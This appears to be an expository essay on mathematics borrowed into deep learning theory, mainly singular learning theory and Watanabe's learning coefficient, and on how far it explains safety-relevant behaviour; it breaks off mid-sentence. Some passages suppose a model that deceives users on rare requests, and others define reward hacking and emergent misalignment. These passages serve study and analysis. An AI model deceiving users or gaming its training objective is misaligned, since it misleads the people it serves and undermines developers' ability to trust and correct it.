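# Borrowed mathematics in deep learning theory and what it explains about safety-relevant behaviour

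## Neural networks as mathematical objects, and what counts as explaining their behaviour

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program called a neural network learns its behaviour from examples. Much of the mathematics that theorists now use to explain neural networks was developed for other problems, in algebraic geometry, the theory of kernels, the kinetic theory of gases, the study of large random matrices, and the physics of disordered magnets. Some of these tools fit neural networks well enough to support real calculations, while others have contributed mostly terminology. To tell them apart, we need to define a few terms, identify what needed explaining, and set a standard for what counts as an explanation.

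### A network with two weights

A neural network is a function $f(x; w)$. The input $x$ is an image or text encoded as numbers, and $w$ is a list of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. In the simplest designs, the function is a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each resulting number. Each number a layer outputs comes from one neuron, and the number of neurons in a layer is its width.

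The smallest useful example has one hidden neuron, no nonlinear step and two weights:

$$f(x; a, b) = abx.$$

The function is a straight line through the origin with slope $ab$. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) counts such deep linear networks among the few settings in which theorists can solve training exactly. Even this small example has most of the oddities that matter.

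Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the network fits the data. Suppose the correct answers are $y = x$ and the inputs have mean square 1. Half the average squared error is then

$$L(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2.$$

The loss, viewed as a function of all the parameters, is called the loss landscape. Gradient descent moves downhill on it by repeating $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Practitioners mostly use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. In this example, the gradient is $\big((ab-1)b,\ (ab-1)a\big)$. Starting from $a=2$, $b=0$, one step with $\eta = 0.1$ leads to $a=2$, $b=0.2$, and the slope $ab$ rises from 0 to 0.4.

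The loss is zero everywhere on the curve $ab=1$, so where training ends depends on where it began. With very small steps, $a^2-b^2$ stays constant during training. A start at $(2,0)$ therefore ends near $(2.06, 0.49)$, and a start from small equal positive weights ends at $(1,1)$, though the network computes the same function at both endpoints.

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes the local curvature. Its eigenvalues are 2 and 0 at $(1,1)$, and 4.25 and 0 at $(2,\tfrac12)$, with the zero in each case corresponding to the direction along the curve. Two settings that compute the same function therefore differ in sharpness by about a factor of two, which is a reason to doubt that curvature alone measures the quality of a solution. The larger eigenvalue, $a^2+b^2$, is also the rate at which the slope responds to further training (for large networks the corresponding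 object is the neural tangent kernel). The same fine-tuning step would thus change the slope about twice as much at $(2,\tfrac12)$ as at $(1,1)$, and no test of the two networks' outputs beforehand could reveal this difference.

A second matrix, the Fisher information, measures how strongly the model's predicted probabilities respond to small changes in each parameter. If the output carries Gaussian noise of variance 1, the matrix for the example is

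$$I(a,b) = \begin{pmatrix} b^2 & ab \\ ab & a^2 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose determinant is zero everywhere. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) gives the standard terms: a model is regular at a parameter setting where this matrix is positive-definite, and singular there otherwise. Textbook statistics mostly concerns regular models. *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models* (2025) makes the contrast with logistic regression, where the matrix is invertible as soon as the input varies at all; for a neural network on the same problem it fails to be invertible over a wide range of parameters. Adding layers does not cure this. According to *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020), many-layered networks are strictly singular.

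There is also a probabilistic way to describe learning. Choose a prior $\varphi(w)$, a probability distribution over parameters before any data. After $n$ examples, with $L_n$ the average negative log-likelihood, the posterior is proportional to $e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)$, and the weight of a region $U$ of parameter space is

$$Z_n(U) = \int_U e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

The region's free energy is $-\log Z_n(U)$, and how it grows with $n$ depends on the geometry of the low-loss set. In the example, every point on $ab=1$ fits equally well, so the prior determines which points are more probable. A standard Gaussian prior gives $(1,1)$ about three times the density of $(2,\tfrac12)$. Gradient descent need not favour the same points. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) relies on the posterior for its own argument, but notes that the parameters training finds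 are not necessarily the most probable ones.

### Why the existing theory was not enough

The example has two weights where one slope would do. Real networks have far more redundant parameters, and often have more parameters than training examples, a condition called overparameterisation. Researchers traditionally expected such a model to memorise its training examples and fail on new ones.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how much memorising a network can do. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes, replaced every training label with a random one, and trained standard networks without changing any settings. These are the accuracies with data augmentation and weight decay (two common devices against overfitting) switched off:

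| Network | Parameters | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

Training on random labels took only modestly longer than training on the true ones. Networks also fitted images of random noise, and one network reached 95.20% training accuracy on ImageNet with about a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

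This is awkward for classical statistical learning theory, which studies the generalisation gap, the difference between a classifier's error rates on its training examples and on new examples from the same source. Its central theorem is that if the class of functions a model can represent has finite capacity, then with enough data the gap is small for every function in the class at once, including whichever one training selects. Capacity is the ability to fit arbitrary labels. One version, the Rademacher complexity, is roughly how well the class fits random labels on average, so the experiment comes close to measuring it directly. The value is near 1, the maximum, so the resulting bound allows any test error.

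The theorem is still true. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) stress in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that its hypothesis does not hold in these cases. They point out that low capacity is needed for a guarantee that covers every possible source of data, but a network can do well on the actual source without such a guarantee. They also argue that more data would not help. If the labels are noisy enough that even the best classifier errs on a fraction $q$ of new cases, a network with zero training error has a gap of at least $q$ between its training error and its error on new cases, however large the training set.

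The popular fix is to say that training prefers simple functions among all those that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems connect generalisation to the simplicity of a *class* of functions, whereas low norm, smoothness and short description are properties of individual functions. They add that how simple a function looks depends on the language used to describe it. Counting parameters does not solve the problem either, since the family $\sin(\alpha x)$ has one parameter and infinite capacity.

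Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, thinks the mystery is overblown, and he has a theorem to point to. Fix a prior $P(h)$ over a countable set of functions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every function $h$ in the set satisfies

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(h)} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}},$$

where $R$ is the true error rate and $\hat R$ the training error rate. If the prior favours functions with short descriptions, the first logarithm is roughly the compressed size of the trained network in bits, times $\log 2$. The capacity of the whole class does not appear.

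For the small Inception network, with the usual 50,000 training images and no training errors, the bound is better than guessing only if the network can be compressed to under about 117,000 bits, or 15 kilobytes. The network occupies 6.6 megabytes at 32 bits per parameter, so it would have to be compressed by a factor of about 450. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels has to contain about 166,000 bits, because the labels carry that much information. Its bound is therefore above 1, as it should be. Given enough compression, the theorem does separate the two columns of the table, and Wilson points to bounds of this family that are informative even for models with billions of parameters.

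The remaining dispute is more about explanation than mathematics. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that such bounds are tight only when the functions that fit the data happen to be compressible under the chosen prior, which is an assumption about the problem. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) makes a related point: the fit between a function and the features of the images explains why the function works on new images, and calling it simple does not. Both objections seem right, and neither challenges the validity of the bound. Measuring a network's compressed size after training gives a certificate, but it does not explain why gradient descent on natural data ends at compressible networks. That question concerns the geometry of the loss landscape and the dynamics of training, where mathematics from other fields had something to offer.

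### Borrowing a theorem and borrowing a word

Here, borrowing mathematics means applying a theorem or calculation from another field after checking that the network satisfies its hypotheses, or stating that it does so only in some idealised limit. The conclusion then follows. Using only another field's vocabulary can suggest good experiments, but it doesn't prove anything about the network.

Statistical physics supplies examples of both, and the word "temperature" is used in each. The posterior $e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)$ has exactly the form of a Gibbs distribution, which physicists use for a system in thermal equilibrium, with $n$ as the inverse temperature. Any calculation that works for Gibbs distributions of this form therefore works for the posterior. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) prints a dictionary in which loss corresponds to energy,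 parameters to microscopic degrees of freedom such as spins, and the noise of stochastic gradient descent to temperature. But this noise differs by direction and changes with the parameters and the data, so, as Huang and Deng note, training need not settle into a Gibbs distribution, and "temperature" is then a helpful figure of speech.

An intermediate case is a real theorem applied to a network that violates its assumptions. The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix computed from independent random data, and people often compare it with the eigenvalues of trained networks' Hessians. Those Hessians have heavier tails than the law predicts. The mismatch can be informative because it shows where the independence assumption fails, but the comparison is not a derivation of the Hessian's spectrum.

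### Four tests

A properly borrowed theorem can explain a lot or very little. Four tests, ordered from weakest to strongest, help judge how much it explains, and the two-weight network can illustrate all of them.

The weakest kind of explanation is description after the fact. If the network starts at $a=b=0.1$ with learning rate 0.01, the loss stays near 0.49 for a long while, then drops quickly to zero. The start is slow because the network begins near the saddle point at the origin, where the gradient vanishes. It would be wrong to call this a phase transition, because there is no large system and no critical value.

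Deriving the behaviour means calculating it from stated assumptions. With equal weights and small steps, the slope $s=ab$ obeys $ds/dt = 2s(1-s)$, where $t$ is the learning rate times the number of steps. The solution is an S-shaped curve that reaches half height after about 230 steps. Simon and colleagues describe a more general 2014 result by Saxe and co-workers for deep linear networks of any depth. Under special starting weights and uncorrelated inputs, the network learns the strongest patterns in the data first, each along its own S-shaped curve.

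A prediction has to be derived before the observation is made. The same equation implies that starting with weights ten times smaller, $a=b=0.01$, should double the wait to about 460 steps. Anyone can check this in a minute, and the result could have been different.

The strongest test of an explanation is whether someone can use the theory to choose a change that alters the behaviour as intended. Unequal starting weights should remove the plateau, and from $(2,0)$ the slope does reach half height in about 17 steps. A tool passes this test only if its calculation was used to choose the intervention, since engineers also achieve a great deal of control without theory. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, randomly cropping the training images raised the Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.31%, but the crops were not chosen using a theorem.

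Simon and colleagues similarly say that a mature theory should start from first principles, make measurable predictions, be useful in practice, and be explicit about where it breaks down. The last requirement needs particular attention, because a tool can meet all four on a network with two weights but fail them all on a language model.

### What average error leaves out

A safety-relevant behaviour is one that affects whether people can trust a trained model. Examples include inventing facts, deception, reward hacking (scoring well on the training objective by means the developers did not intend), and emergent misalignment (broad misconduct that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow task). Most of the theory above instead concerns a model's average error on new examples from the same source as its training data.

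An average error can be exactly right and still be uninformative about rare failures. Suppose a model deceives its user on one request in 10,000. Eliminating the deception would change the error rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, far smaller than any difference we expect a theory of test error to resolve. A language model's loss may not reflect the deception at all, because it measures how well the model predicts text, and a fluent falsehood can be very predictable.

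A deeper problem is that the training data may not determine which function the network learns. Every solution on the curve $ab=1$ gives the same function, but in a large network, solutions with equal loss can compute their answers in different ways, agreeing on everything that resembles the training data and differing elsewhere. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues base their argument on this underspecification. Current methods for controlling a model's behaviour, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples or training on human preferences, shape the data and so affect the model's internal workings only indirectly. Testing then samples the behaviour only in situations that somebody thought of. They conclude that standard testing cannot give adequate assurance for widely deployed, generally capable systems. That seems correct, but it does not show that the mathematics they favour can provide this assurance.

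Simon and colleagues, who are optimistic about theory, concede a good part of this. The theory they see emerging describes coarse aggregate statistics. They compare it to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its personality and goals to psychology, and they place their own subject farthest from psychology. They hope the theory will help safety largely indirectly, by giving regulators clearer concepts and giving researchers who study networks' internal mechanisms firmer foundations.

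Theorists can use the same mathematics to study more than average error. The posterior weight of a region of parameter space, or the response of an output to one step of fine-tuning, is also defined when the output is a lie. The difficulty is to express the behaviour as a quantity the theory can handle, and then to show that the theory's assumptions hold in a model large enough to show that behaviour.

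## Resolution of singularities and Watanabe's learning coefficient

Statisticians have a good approximation for the integral $Z_n(U)$, the posterior weight of a region, for regular models, but it fails for neural networks. At the end of the twentieth century, Sumio Watanabe found one that also works for singular models. It uses a theorem about singular surfaces that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 for reasons unrelated to data. The theory that grew out of Watanabe's work is called singular learning theory.

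### Where the Gaussian approximation fails

It helps to measure the loss from its lowest possible value. Let $q(x)$ be the distribution the data come from and $p(x|w)$ the model's distribution at parameter setting $w$. The divergence between them,

$$K(w) = \int q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x|w)}\,dx,$$

is zero where the model matches the source exactly and positive elsewhere. The average loss equals $K(w)$ plus a constant, so if we ignore sampling noise for the moment, the integral we need is

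$$Z(n) = \int e^{-nK(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

In a regular model, $K$ has a single zero $w_0$ and looks like a bowl around it, curving upwards in all $d$ directions. Replacing $K$ by its quadratic approximation, with Hessian $H$, gives a Gaussian integral:

$$Z(n) \approx \varphi(w_0)\left(\frac{2\pi}{n}\right)^{d/2}\frac{1}{\sqrt{\det H}}.$$

Its negative logarithm is $\tfrac{d}{2}\log n$ plus a constant. Each parameter contributes $\tfrac12\log n$, because $n$ examples determine it to a precision of about $1/\sqrt n$. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard formula for choosing between models, uses this penalty. *Singular learning theory* (Pepin Lehalleur, 2024) presents the companion result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which says that under technical conditions the posterior of a regular model approaches a normal distribution.

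When the correct slope is 1, the two-weight network $f = abx$ is flat along the curve $ab=1$, so $\det H = 0$ there and the formula gives infinite posterior weight. We can fix this by ignoring the flat direction and counting one parameter instead of two, because the curve is smooth and the loss rises quadratically as we move off it. When the correct slope is 0, the zero set is $ab = 0$, two lines that cross at the origin. $K$ is then proportional to $a^2b^2$, which has no quadratic part at the origin, so no Gaussian fits there.

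*Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) describes a further difficulty, which arises because the loss measured on a finite sample fluctuates around its average. The natural way to study this fluctuation is to divide it by $\sqrt{K}$, but on the zero set the ratio becomes $0/0$ and has no unique limit. A theory of singular models therefore has to describe the fluctuation in the low-loss region as well as measure the region's volume.

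### Hironaka's change of coordinates

An analytic function is one that equals a convergent power series near every point. Hironaka's theorem covers every such function that is not identically zero. In the form Watanabe uses, it provides a new space with coordinates $u$ and a map $w = g(u)$ back to the original parameters, such that near each point of the new space

$$K(g(u)) = u_1^{2k_1}\cdots u_d^{2k_d}, \qquad \varphi(g(u))\,|g'(u)| = b(u)\,|u_1^{h_1}\cdots u_d^{h_d}|.$$

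The exponents are non-negative integers, $b$ is a positive function, and $|g'(u)|$ is the factor by which $g$ scales volume. The map is one-to-one away from the zero set. In the new coordinates, the zero set is a collection of crossing coordinate planes $u_j = 0$, however complicated it was originally.

Mathematicians build $g$ out of steps called blow-ups. Blowing up the plane at a point replaces the point with the set of all directions through it, so two curves that crossed at that point with different slopes no longer meet there. Hironaka proved that finitely many blow-ups are enough, but they can be hard to compute. Lin (2010) noted in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* that programs for resolving singularities existed, but his statistical problems were too big for them.

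### From a zeta function to the free energy

Watanabe's argument starts from a function of a complex number $z$, which Israel Gel'fand had introduced:

$$\zeta(z) = \int K(w)^z\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

The integral converges when the real part of $z$ is positive. In Hironaka's coordinates, apart from the harmless factor $b(u)$, it splits near each point into a product of one-variable integrals,

$$\int_0^1 u_j^{2k_jz+h_j}\,du_j = \frac{1}{2k_jz+h_j+1}.$$

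Each of these has a pole at $z = -(h_j+1)/(2k_j)$ and is defined everywhere else. So $\zeta$ extends to the whole complex plane except for isolated poles, which are all negative rational numbers. The largest pole is $-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, and the order of that pole is the multiplicity $m$. The learning coefficient is the smallest value of $(h_j+1)/(2k_j)$ over all coordinates and all parts of the new space, and $m$ is the greatest number of coordinates that attain this minimum at one place. Every resolution of the singularity gives the same $\lambda$ and $m$, because the definition of $\zeta$ doesn't involve a resolution.

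This use of Hironaka's theorem is due to Michael Atiyah. Joseph Bernstein's work, and the theory that now carries his name and Mikio Sato's, provides a route without any resolution. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, states the key fact: there is a differential operator $D$ and a polynomial $b(z)$ with

$$D\,K(w)^{z+1} = b(z)\,K(w)^z.$$

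For $K = w^2$ we can take $D$ to be the second derivative, which gives $DK^{z+1} = b(z)K^z$ with $b(z) = (2z+2)(2z+1)$. Substituting this identity into $\zeta(z)$ and integrating by parts gives a similar integral with $z+1$ in place of $z$, divided by $b(z)$. This extends $\zeta$ one unit to the left, and repeating the step extends it to the whole plane. Poles can only occur at the roots of $b$ or at those roots shifted left by whole numbers. Here the largest root is $-\tfrac12$, so $\lambda=\tfrac12$, the value for a regular model with one parameter.

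The largest pole controls volume. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the prior probability that $K(w) < \varepsilon$. The zeta function is an integral transform (the Mellin transform) of the density with which $K$ takes each small value, and inverting the transform gives

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx C\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\right)^{m-1}$$

for small $\varepsilon$. Logarithms aside, halving the permitted excess loss multiplies the volume by $2^{-\lambda}$. In other words, we need $\lambda$ more bits of precision in the parameters for each halving. A regular model needs $d/2$.

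The volume law also gives the scaling of the posterior weight. The factor $e^{-nK}$ suppresses contributions from points where $K$ is much above $1/n$, so $Z(n)$ behaves like $V(1/n)$, that is, like $n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$. Geometers already knew these results; Pepin Lehalleur credits Arnold, Gusein-Zade and Varchenko with the equivalence of the pole, the volume law and the behaviour of the integral.

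Watanabe added the treatment of random data. In the new coordinates the troublesome fluctuation is divisible by $\sqrt K$, so there is no longer any $0/0$. Writing $u^k$ for $u_1^{k_1}\cdots u_d^{k_d}$, the divergence measured on a sample becomes

$$K_n(g(u)) = u^{2k} - \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\,u^k\,\xi_n(u),$$

where $\xi_n$ has a definite value even on the zero set and converges to a Gaussian process, a random function whose values are jointly normal. The noise turns out to affect only terms that stay bounded as $n$ grows. The free energy of the whole model is therefore

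$$F_n = nL_n(w_0) + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O_p(1),$$

where $O_p(1)$ stands for that bounded random remainder. A regular model has $\lambda = d/2$ and $m=1$, which recovers the BIC.

If we predict by averaging over the posterior, the expected loss on the next example equals the expected increase in free energy from adding that example to the data. The $\lambda\log n$ term in the free energy increases by $\lambda\log(n+1)-\lambda\log n$, which is about $\lambda/n$, so the expected generalisation error is $\lambda/n$, plus smaller terms.

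Watanabe's theory assumes that the examples are independent draws from one source, the parameters lie in a bounded set, the prior is positive on the zero set, and $K$ is analytic. The model must also either be able to represent the source exactly or satisfy a condition on the variance of its log-likelihoods. Networks with ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, are not analytic in their weights. Pepin Lehalleur says that researchers currently pretend these networks are analytic, and that this seems to work.

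### Four zero sets

The bowl $K = a^2+b^2$ is a regular case that we can also solve by blowing up. Substituting $a = u$ and $b = uv$ gives $K = u^2(1+v^2)$, with area factor $|u|$. Since $1+v^2$ is never zero, only the powers of $u$ matter. These are $2k=2$ and $h=1$, so $\lambda = (1+1)/2 = 1$. Swapping $a$ and $b$ covers the vertical direction and gives the same answer. We can check this directly, because the region $K<\varepsilon$ is a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, in which $\varepsilon$ has exponent 1.

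For the crossing $K = a^2b^2$, $K$ already has the form that Hironaka's theorem provides, so no resolution is needed. Each coordinate has $2k=2$ and $h=0$, which gives $\tfrac12$. Hence $\lambda=\tfrac12$, and $m=2$ because both coordinates give this value at the same point. With a uniform prior on the unit square, the zeta function is $1/(2z+1)^2$, and the area where $K<\varepsilon$ is $\sqrt\varepsilon\,(1+\tfrac12\log\tfrac1\varepsilon)$.

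The cusp $K = (a^2-b^3)^2$ is less obvious. Its zero set is a curve with a sharp point at the origin. Put $a = u^3$ and $b = u^2v$, so that

$$K = u^{12}(1-v^3)^2,$$

with area factor $3u^4$. The coordinate $u$ gives $(4+1)/12 = 5/12$. The other factor vanishes at $v=1$, on the smooth part of the curve, and gives $\tfrac12$. The smaller value wins, so $\lambda = 5/12$ and $m=1$. This substitution compresses three ordinary blow-ups, which produce the ratios $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac5{12}$ in turn.

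Here are the penalties $\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n$ at $n = 10{,}000$, together with the smooth curve $ab=1$ for comparison:

| $K$ | Zero set | $\lambda$ | $m$ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a^2+b^2$ | a point | 1 | 1 | 9.2 |
| $(ab-1)^2$ | a smooth curve | 1/2 | 1 | 4.6 |
| $(a^2-b^3)^2$ | a curve with a cusp | 5/12 | 1 | 3.8 |
| $a^2b^2$ | two crossing lines | 1/2 | 2 | 2.4 |

The BIC penalty is 9.2 in every row because every row has two parameters. The penalties leave out constants, but these are modest for the bowl and the crossing. Computing $-\log Z(n)$ exactly, with the same uniform prior on the unit square, gives 9.5 for the bowl and 3.0 for the crossing. The rows for $(ab-1)^2$ and $a^2b^2$ belong to the same network, with true slopes of 1 and 0 respectively, so the penalty depends on what the network has to learn as well as on its architecture.

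In the cusp example, the posterior eventually gathers around the sharp point, because the volume is concentrated there, but this happens very slowly. The weight of any fixed stretch of the smooth curve, relative to the neighbourhood of the cusp, falls only as $n^{-1/12}$, so reducing it tenfold would take $10^{12}$ times as much data.

### Networks with known coefficients

Since $\lambda$ depends on the unknown distribution that generates the data, researchers estimate it for real networks by sampling. Exact values are still useful for checking these estimates and for seeing how redundancy affects $\lambda$.

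The best-understood case is reduced-rank regression, a linear network with one hidden layer that computes $ABx$ for two matrices $A$ and $B$. Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe found its learning coefficient for all layer sizes in 2005, and Aoyagi extended the result to linear networks of any depth in 2024. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, quotes the special case where both matrices are $d\times d$, $d$ is even, and the true map is zero. The network has $2d^2$ weights, so a regular model of the same size would have $\lambda = d^2$, but the exact value for this network is $3d^2/8$.

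With $d=100$, $\lambda$ is 3,750, compared with the 10,000 expected from the parameter count. Fitting a single $100\times100$ matrix directly gives a regular model with 10,000 weights and $\lambda = 5{,}000$. Writing the matrix as a product doubles the number of weights but lowers the expected error by a quarter. The advantage disappears if the true matrix has full rank, because $\lambda$ is then $d^2/2$ either way. Still, this is a proven counterexample to the belief that extra parameters must hurt generalisation.

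The learning coefficient is much harder to compute for nonlinear networks. Aoyagi obtained exact values for networks with one hidden layer of tanh neurons and a single input. Kurumadani derived an upper bound for networks with one hidden layer and almost any analytic activation function. The bound applies at a singular point where all the weights of the redundant neurons are zero.

Kurumadani explains the bound with a shopping analogy. Take the small network $a\sin(bx)+c\sin(dx)$ from Watanabe's *A Limit Theorem in Singular Regression Problem* (2009), where the true function is zero. The two incoming weights, $b$ and $d$, give us a budget of 2, and the two outgoing weights, $a$ and $c$, limit us to two items. The prices are the powers in the sine's power series, $1, 3, 5,\dots$, with one item available at each price. We buy the item priced at 1, then spend the remaining 1 on a third of the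 item priced at 3, for a total of $4/3$ items. The bound is half that total, $\lambda\le 2/3$, and it is exact with a single input. A regular model with four weights would have $\lambda=2$.

With more inputs the bound can be loose. In the square linear case it gives $d^2/2$, while the exact value is $3d^2/8$. No comparable formula exists for the transformer networks used in modern language models.

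### Does the learning coefficient explain generalisation?

The posterior favours regions with low $\lambda$, and low $\lambda$ means few effective parameters. This would explain why overparameterised networks generalise if few effective parameters meant a simple function, and if simple functions generalised. Joar Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, disputes the step from few effective parameters to a simple function.

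Skalse's example is a model with 15 parameters that learns polynomials of degree four:

$$f(x) = \theta_1+\theta_2\theta_3x+\theta_4\theta_5\theta_6x^2+\theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\theta_{10}x^3+\theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15}x^4.$$

Skalse argues that, given the single data point $(1,1)$, the solution with the lowest $\lambda$ is $x^4$, because so many parameters can vary without changing the function. Yet $x^4$ is not intuitively the simplest guess, so the model selects the wrong function even though the theory's assumptions all hold. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on applying Watanabe's theory to neural networks, commented below the post that the zero function also leaves many parameters free, and that he was not sure which of the two had the lower $\lambda$.

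If the data come from one of these polynomials and include at least five different inputs, every polynomial in the model has the same $\lambda$, namely $5/2$. This follows from the four zero sets above. $K$ is equivalent to a sum of squared errors in the five coefficients, and each coefficient has its own separate parameters, so the five values of $\lambda$ add. If a coefficient's true value is not zero, its zero set is a smooth surface, with $\lambda=\tfrac12$ and $m=1$. If the true value is zero and the coefficient is a product of $k$ parameters, the zero set is a crossing, with $\lambda=\tfrac12$ and $m=k$. The penalties therefore differ only in the $\log\log n$ term. The penalty is $\tfrac52\log n-10\log\log n$ for a constant function and $\tfrac52\log n-6\log\log n$ for $x^4$. The constant has the *lower* penalty, so the example shows the opposite of what Skalse intended. If we take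 the example's single data point literally, so that every input is $x=1$, all solutions again have the same $\lambda$, this time $\tfrac12$.

A one-parameter example does work, though. Let $f(x) = (1+t^3)x^2$. At $t=0$ this is the function $x^2$, with $K$ proportional to $t^6$ and $\lambda=\tfrac16$. At $t=-1$ it is the zero function, with $\lambda=\tfrac12$. The simpler function has the higher learning coefficient, so Skalse's conclusion that a low learning coefficient need not mean a simple function still holds, even though the polynomial example fails.

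Murfet accepted that conclusion at once. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function, is a property of the function alone, whereas the learning coefficient measures how difficult it is to refine an almost correct parameter setting *in a given model*. Murfet then separated two questions that people tend to confuse. The first is how an overparameterised model can generalise well at all. He thinks the theory comes close to answering it, subject to doubts about the infinite-data limit and about whether gradient descent resembles sampling from the posterior. The second is why neural networks, among all such models, do generalise well on natural data. He says the known results are far from answering this, and he conceded that introductory writing about the theory had led some readers to think otherwise.

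Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, was less conciliatory. Skalse had written that the theory abstracts away from the prior and from the map between parameters and functions. Foré replied that $\lambda$ is defined from the data source, the prior and that map together, and that in the polynomial example the odd map is what is supposed to cause trouble. He added that $\lambda/n$ is a real result about generalisation in the average case, whereas classical capacity bounds concern the worst case, and suggested that the deep learning community is interested in something else.

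Foré is right about the definition, but Skalse's objection does show that the theorem takes $\lambda$ as an input. To explain why a particular network generalises, someone must show that $\lambda$ is small for that architecture on that kind of data, and nobody has done this except for linear networks and a few small nonlinear ones. Murfet himself says that the theory reduces the question of why networks generalise to the question of why quantities such as $\lambda$ are small, which is progress, but only on the first part of the problem.

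Skalse also objects to the limit of infinite data, where classical theory already guarantees good generalisation. This understates Watanabe's result, which gives the rate of improvement and so can distinguish two models that both eventually generalise well. The worry about finite data is more serious, because a correct prediction of where the posterior ends up can be a poor guide to where it is now. For $K=a^2b^2$, which is zero along two crossing lines, all the posterior weight gathers at the crossing point in the limit. But with a uniform prior on the unit square and 10,000 examples, ignoring sampling noise, only 18% of the weight lies where both coordinates are below 0.1. Reaching half takes about 14 million examples.

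### What the geometry adds to counting

Skalse prefers a different explanation, in which simple functions correspond to vastly more of a neural network's parameter settings than complex ones do, and training behaves roughly like picking at random among the settings that fit the data. If both claims are true, they explain generalisation without singularities, provided that real problems tend to have simple solutions, which Skalse admits is an assumption about the world. A related complaint is that the useful idea in singular learning theory is just counting redundant parameters, which people were already doing in the 1990s without algebraic geometry.

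This complaint has some merit. In the square linear network with true map zero, the solutions of $AB=0$ form several overlapping families, one for each possible rank of $A$. For even $d$, the largest family is the one where $A$ has rank $d/2$, and it has dimension $5d^2/4$. Subtracting this from the $2d^2$ weights leaves $3d^2/4$ effective parameters, and half of that is $3d^2/8$, which is exactly $\lambda$. This calculation uses only elementary linear algebra, but we need Aoyagi and Watanabe's theorem to know that its result equals $\lambda$.

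But counting sometimes gives the wrong value. For the cusp it gives $\tfrac12$, whereas the true value is $5/12$. For the network of two sine neurons, the zero set has dimension two in a space of four, so counting gives $\lambda=1$, while the true value is $2/3$. In both cases a singular point has more low-loss volume around it than one would expect from the dimension of the zero set. So Hironaka's theorem contributes something even in a network with four weights, though how much it contributes in one with billions is unknown.

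Both sides of the argument expect the theory to be more useful for abrupt changes during learning. To see why, divide parameter space into regions, each with its own lowest loss $L_k$ and learning coefficient $\lambda_k$. Watanabe shows that, to leading order, the posterior favours the region with the smallest

$$nL_k + \lambda_k\log n.$$

Suppose one region has $\lambda=5$ and a second has $\lambda=50$ but a loss lower by 0.01. With little data, the first region has the lower free energy. The two free energies are equal at about 48,600 examples, and beyond that nearly all the weight moves to the second region. This shift can be sudden, even though the data accumulate steadily.

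Watanabe connects this with AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their designers intend. Such a jump makes it hard to judge whether learning has gone wrong, and because many parameter settings give the same function, inspecting the weights does not reveal whether the model has learned what its designer meant. These are reasons for concern more than solutions. The formula ranks regions by loss and learning coefficient, and neither measures whether the networks in a region are honest. To apply the formula to deception, someone would have to show that honest and deceptive solutions lie in different regions, and that these regions differ enough in $L_k$ or $\lambda_k$ to matter for the amount of data used.

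## Measuring the learning coefficient in trained language models

No formula gives the learning coefficient of a transformer, so researchers use sampling to estimate the local learning coefficient, which depends only on the low-loss region around one trained parameter setting $w^*$. Edmund Lau and co-workers published the standard method in 2023, and most experiments in singular learning theory build on it.

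### Sampling near the trained weights

The method starts at $w^*$ and takes many noisy gradient steps:

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{2}\Big(n\beta\,\nabla L_n(w) + \gamma\,(w-w^*)\Big) + \sqrt{\eta}\;\xi.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\xi$ is fresh Gaussian noise at each step. The gradient pulls the weights towards lower loss, the term with $\gamma$ pulls them back towards $w^*$, and the noise pushes them outwards. The inverse temperature $n\beta$ sets how much the loss counts against the noise. This procedure is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), and in practice each gradient comes from a random batch of examples. With small steps and a long run, the settings it visits are roughly a sample from a posterior confined to the neighbourhood of $w^*$. In the form that Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, give, the estimate is

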